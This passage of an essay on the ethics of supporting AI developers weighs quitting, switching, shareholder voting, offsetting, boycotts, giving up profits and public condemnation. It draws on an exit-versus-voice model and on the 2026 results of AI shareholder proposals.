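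The panel's expertise also covers only part of the question. If nearly all structural engineers agree that a bridge will collapse, that is a strong reason to believe it, but their agreement that its owner should pay for the repairs would only show what they consider fair. Someone with no training in engineering may have an equally good argument for a different answer. Saeri and colleagues make a similar point when they call disagreement about responsibility largely normative, meaning that it depends on values that more data would not settle. The panel may also lean towards concern, because some members volunteered and all of them specialise in AI risk. A legislator can still reasonably use the ratings to decide which organisations are best placed to reduce a risk, but the experts were never asked whether the buyer or the early funder owes anything.

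## What a contributor should do next

A contributor can respond in at least eight ways, and many people will combine two or three of them.

| Response | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The reason for the support has failed, or stopping costs little | One departure has a tiny effect |
| Switch developer | A rival does the same job and is clearly more careful | The industry keeps the money |
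| Use the free version | She needs the product only now and then | Her attention and data still help the developer |
| Stay and press for change | She has a board seat, a large contract or a vote that can count | Otherwise nobody has to listen |
| Offset | Stopping would cost her a lot | Nobody can measure how much risk a donation removes |
| Withdraw an endorsement | The developer dropped the practices she praised, or she never checked them | People who relied on it may not hear |
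| Give up profits | She made money from support she now thinks was wrong | The developer has already used her money |
| Carry on | Her reason still holds on the date she set for checking it | She may stop checking |

A subscriber who opens the chatbot twice a month can move to the free version and lose almost nothing. A firm that buys 1,000 licences can do more by staying than by leaving, if it renews only on condition that the developer publishes outside testers' results. The early funder should normally keep her board seat while her votes can still change decisions. If the other directors keep overruling her on safety, her presence mainly reassures outsiders, and she should resign and say why.

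Shareholders have to choose between leaving and pressing for change, because anyone who sells her shares gives up her votes.

### Leaving or voting

*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares the two strategies in a mathematical model. (Oliver Hart later signed the "MisAnthropic" statement.) Each company in the model does harm *h* to people around the world unless it pays a cost *d* to become clean. Society gains from the change if *h* exceeds *d*. Each person gives other people's welfare a weight λ between 0 and 1, so someone with a λ of 0.1 would pay up to 10 cents to spare others $1 of harm. Everyone knows the size of the harm and chooses actions only for their results.

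Suppose the shareholders hold a binding vote. A shareholder who owns a fraction *s* of the company votes for the change if:

λ × (h − (1 − s) × d) > s × d

The right side is her own loss. The left side is the harm prevented minus the other shareholders' losses, with the result multiplied by the weight she gives to others. If she owns a tiny fraction of many companies, her own loss is close to zero, so even slight concern for others is enough. Broccardo and colleagues conclude that if most investors care even slightly, voting produces the best outcome for society.

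Their example is the chemical company DuPont, which in 1984 could have burned a toxic substance for $19 million but released it into the Ohio River, doing an estimated $350 million of harm. An investor with $500,000 spread across the American market would have lost 19 cents if DuPont had burned it. The Bronfman family, with about 20 per cent of DuPont, would have lost $3.8 million. (There is no evidence that the family took part in the decision.)

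Boycotts and share sales work only if people care much more, because selfish buyers take up part of what the others refuse. If a company could prevent $1 billion of harm for $100 million, a boycott could last in the model only if some customers' concern (λ) was at least 0.075. Every company would become clean only if all customers cared that much. Some boycotts also do more harm than good, because people can boycott a company over a harm that would cost more to prevent than the damage it causes.

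AI risk falls on people everywhere, like the harm in the model, but nobody knows how large it is. A shareholder who thinks the risk is close to zero will vote against an expensive precaution, however much she cares about others. In addition, most American shareholder proposals are only requests, which a board may ignore.

The result doesn't hold where founders control the votes. Broccardo and colleagues give Mark Zuckerberg's company, Meta, as an example of a company where shareholders can't feasibly press for change by voting. Founders held 60.8 per cent of the votes at Meta and 52.9 per cent at Alphabet in 2026, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote. Anthropic's founders also hold a majority of the votes.

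At such a company, the outcome depends on how much the founders care. Suppose a founder owns 10 per cent of the shares, and a $10 billion precaution would prevent $50 billion of expected harm. He would lose $1 billion, so he would need a λ above 0.024 to support it, while a small investor would need a λ only slightly above zero. A founder who cares a great deal could also adopt a precaution that other shareholders would reject.

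Shareholder votes can have more effect at Amazon and Microsoft, where no founder holds a majority of the votes. A saver whose fund manager votes on her behalf can move her money to a manager whose voting policy she prefers. That changes how many votes each manager casts, whereas Berk and van Binsbergen found that selling a share to another investor barely affects the company's cost of capital.

### What AI shareholder proposals ask for

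AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta won 7.6 per cent support on average in 2026, down from 21.4 per cent in 2024. Few had much to do with catastrophe. The most popular, on how data centres and AI would affect the company's emissions targets, won 18.4 per cent at Amazon. Another, on the risks of improperly using outside data to build AI, won 12.3 per cent at Alphabet and 10.2 per cent at Meta.

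The proposal closest to AI risk was for Alphabet to make its board's audit committee formally responsible for overseeing AI. Supporters argued that this would bring specialised expertise and dedicated attention, according to PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. Alphabet's board replied that it had set up a risk and compliance committee in October 2025. That committee met once that year, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026). The proposal won 3.7 per cent of the vote.

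Most outside investors also opposed the AI proposals, so the founders' votes do not explain these defeats. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates the results without the ten-vote shares, nearly all held by insiders, by assuming that all of those votes followed the board's advice. Support for giving every share one vote rises from 31 to 96 per cent, but support for the data proposal rises only to 38 per cent, and for the audit committee proposal to 12 per cent. Glass Lewis suggests that outside investors are reluctant to override a board unless a proposal identifies a clear problem and a sensible remedy. A worried shareholder should therefore ask for something specific, such as independent tests before each release.

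A proposal can also be useful without passing. Norway's sovereign wealth fund backed one calling for a report on how Alphabet oversees risks related to government AI contracts. The proposal won only 6 per cent of the vote, but Fortune's *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (2026) reports that its supporters expected to lose and hoped to put pressure on management.

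In 2025, more than 26 per cent of shareholder votes at Microsoft supported a proposal for a report on whether the company's checks prevent human rights abuses. The proposal concerns whether customers such as armed forces misuse Microsoft's AI and cloud services, but it is not specifically about catastrophe. It was due for another vote on 8 December 2026, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026).

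Some proposals that mention AI are about money. For the 2027 meetings, SOC Investment Group has asked Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to disclose what they earn from AI and what they would need to earn to justify their spending. The group's page *Artificial Intelligence* presents this as information for investors. Disclosure might slow development if the returns are poor, but it could speed it up if they are good.

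Shareholders may soon find it harder to make such requests. In September 2026 the head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed ending the agency's oversight of the shareholder proposal process. Reuters' *Microsoft to keep shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (2026) reports that Microsoft agreed to keep its existing entry requirements for a year.

### Whether a donation can cancel the risk

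Someone who keeps paying an AI developer may want to offset the risk by funding something that lowers it as much as her payment raised it. The philosophical debate about offsetting comes from climate change. In a summary for Stockholm University's *Higher Seminar in Practical Philosophy* (2022), Christian Barry asks when a person may defend a risky act by saying that it belongs to a set of acts that together put nobody at risk. He and Garrett Cullity answer that this can depend on the form of the offset.

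Barry and Cullity distinguish two ways a driver can offset a tonne of carbon. She sequesters if she pays for a machine to remove a tonne from the air, which leaves the atmosphere as it was before her drive. She forestalls if she pays a village to replace its coal stoves, which prevents other people's emissions but leaves her own in the air. Barry and Cullity argue that sequestering will often make the drive permissible and forestalling typically will not. Berkey (2024), in *When Is It Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, doubts that the distinction matters so much. His doubt is reasonable if both offsets leave everyone facing the same danger.

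A donation to AI safety is more like the stoves. The developer keeps the subscriber's $20 and whatever that money bought, and the donation works only through what other people then do. On Barry and Cullity's view, such a donation would typically not make the subscription permissible, though it could for someone who judges by expected effects.

The philosopher Orri Stefánsson objects that offsets do not protect the people whom the emissions endanger. Driving a car might contribute to a flood in one town while the offset prevents a flood in another. In *Another Shake of the Bag*, Barry and Cullity reply by comparing emitting and offsetting to shaking the bag before a lottery that decides who will be harmed. The shake may well change who loses, but it makes nobody's chances worse.

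Stefánsson's objection has little force against offsetting extinction risk, since a single catastrophe would kill everybody. It has more force against offsetting misuse, because a donation that helps one country detect new diseases does little for people elsewhere whom the same AI system endangers.

Berkey's *Offsetting Risks to the Unjustly Advantaged* reports Stefánsson's conclusion that people have stronger reasons to give to highly effective charities than to offset. *Why I Should Still Offset Rather Than Do More Good* (2022) replies that even an incomplete offset can fulfil some of the duties we owe to the particular people we put at risk. Similarly, a driver who dents a neighbour's car should pay for the repair even if a charity could do more good with the money. With AI, offsetting and doing the most good usually conflict little, because anyone who thinks her subscription does serious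 harm will probably also think that reducing AI risk is among the best uses of a donation.

The greatest difficulty is that nobody knows what the donation achieves. People can measure carbon in tonnes, but AI risk has no comparable unit. Dickens's estimates of $4 and $209 for offsetting a $240 subscription assume that the recipient's work succeeds. If the work has only a one in four chance of succeeding and otherwise achieves nothing, those sums rise to $16 and $836. Some safety research also makes AI products more reliable and easier to sell, which could speed up development.

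An offset for AI risk would therefore have to:

- lower the kind of risk that the payment raised, whether loss of control or misuse
- take effect before the more dangerous systems arrive
- pay for work that nobody else would have funded
- be large enough to allow for the chance of failure
- avoid helping developers to build more powerful systems sooner.

No donor can currently show that her donation meets all of these conditions. *Carbon Offsetting* (2024) argues that people should offset their emissions but that avoiding them is morally preferable, and it is sensible to view AI subscriptions the same way. An offset also cancels only the added risk. A researcher who misled the public about a developer's safety still has to correct what she said, however much she donates.

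### When to join a boycott

Some boycotts succeed only if enough people expect them to. In the earlier example, where $100 million would prevent $1 billion of harm, suppose the most concerned customers have a λ between 0.075 and 0.1. A boycott may then last once it has enough members, but nobody has sufficient reason to join first.

A person who could join a boycott with little sacrifice has a duty to do so if it demands something that would lower the risk and enough others are likely to take part. QuitGPT's demands were mainly political, so concern about extinction gave people little reason to join. If too few others are ready, she can promise to cancel her subscription once, say, a million people have made the same promise. She loses nothing if the campaign fails, and her promise shows the others that they would not be acting alone. Someone with a large audience may have to do more, such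 as organising the promise.

A boycott also has to last long enough to work. Broccardo and colleagues note that once a company has changed, its critics are tempted to go back to cheaper products from companies that have not. A developer that expects this has less reason to give in. Organisations can make more credible promises than individuals because outsiders can check whether they keep them. In June 2020, for example, the consumer goods company Unilever announced that it would stop advertising on Facebook and Twitter for the rest of the year.

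A boycott can succeed without a large fall in sales. In a study cited by Broccardo and colleagues, 24 of 90 American boycotts at least partly achieved their aims, and other research suggests that boycotts work mostly by damaging a company's reputation. A person may therefore have good reason to join a boycott that costs the developer little money, if it draws attention to a well-founded complaint.

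### Sacrifice by people who depend on AI

Suppose a translator would lose $10,000 a year without her chatbot. On the figures stipulated earlier, her $240 subscription causes between $25 and $25,000 of expected harm, depending on how she judges the slack in the system and the direction of the effect. She can keep it if the harm is $25, but at $25,000 the harm is greater than her loss. Need is also a weaker defence for causing harm than for failing to help; a factory owner, for example, can't keep poisoning a river just because his business depends on it.

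But the factory's harm is known, whereas the translator has no good way of telling which figure is right. It would be unreasonable to expect her to give up her living on that evidence. She can still take smaller steps, such as cancelling subscriptions she doesn't need, switching if another system works equally well, and checking at each renewal whether she still depends on the chatbot. An employee whose firm requires the chatbot need not resign either, though she can raise her concerns when the firm renews its licences.

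We can ask more of people who would lose only a luxury. If the buyer sells her AI shares and puts the money in an ordinary fund, she may earn less, but she can still pay the rent.

### Profits from a developer

The early funder could become very rich if the developer succeeds. If her support was justified, she may keep the profit as she would any other. If it was not, the profit comes partly from risks that the developer imposed on people without compensating them, and she has a reason to give it up even if her money made no difference. Similarly, a person who unknowingly buys a stolen painting should return it, even if somebody else would otherwise have bought it.

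The people exposed to AI risk are too numerous to repay, so the closest equivalent is for a contributor to spend her profit on reducing the risk, as Jaan Tallinn says he does. The amount should reflect what she gained by choosing the developer over an ordinary investment. If $10,000 in the developer's shares grew to $15,000, and an ordinary fund would have turned it into $11,000, she gained $4,000.

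She also has a practical reason to sell. A shareholder loses money if the public decides the developer is dangerous, which makes it harder for her to judge the evidence fairly. This matters most for people whose opinions others rely on, such as the researcher.

### The case for public condemnation

Condemning someone in public has effects of its own, so the fact that they deserve blame is not enough to justify it.

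Some campaigners want the public to shame everyone who leads, works for, funds or defends AI developers. They argue that people judge individuals as well as policies, and that someone who says a company may kill everybody's children, but treats its staff as respected colleagues, sounds as if she doesn't believe it. They also say that a decade of polite persuasion has failed, and that very high salaries help staff ignore their doubts.

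Shame may also work where a consumer boycott would not. A developer can replace a subscriber's $20 more easily than a leading researcher. Broccardo and colleagues expect boycotts by workers to be more effective than boycotts by customers where staff with the right skills are hard to find.

### The case against it

Such pressure can succeed even if the accusers are wrong. If AI risk is small, or a careful developer reduces it, the campaign will have harmed innocent people. It may also drive out the most conscientious employees first and leave their jobs to people who care less.

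Condemnation can make people stop listening. At least one safety researcher at OpenAI has said that comparisons with Nazis make them less willing to talk to critics. An accuser who turns out to be mistaken can't easily undo the damage, particularly if she called someone evil instead of saying that what he did was wrong. Critics also need insiders to report dangers, and insiders are less likely to come forward if critics will despise them whatever they do.

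These objections are strong against blanket condemnation but much weaker against criticism of a particular decision. If a chief executive releases a system after his own testers warn against it, the public should know what happened and who was responsible. How severely we blame someone should depend on what they did, what they knew and what they could have changed.

| Person | Knowledge and power | Fitting response if the conduct was wrong |
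|---|---|---|
| Chief executive or director | Sees internal tests and can delay a release | Public blame, by name, for the decision |
| Early funder on the board | Can question managers and vote | A public demand to explain her votes |
| Senior engineer | Understands the system and is hard to replace | Direct criticism of the work, and public blame for hiding a danger |
| Safety researcher at a developer | Knows a lot and may lower the risk | Questions about what the work has changed |
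| Endorser or paid defender | Controls what they tell the public | Public correction, and blame if they misled people knowingly |
| Small shareholder | Has read the warnings but has few votes | Private argument |
| Subscriber | Knows little and controls almost nothing | Information and an invitation to act |

Critics have to apply the same standard to every developer, including their favourite. They should also look at their own conduct, because an engineer they accuse of recklessness will reasonably ask why they pay for the system he builds.
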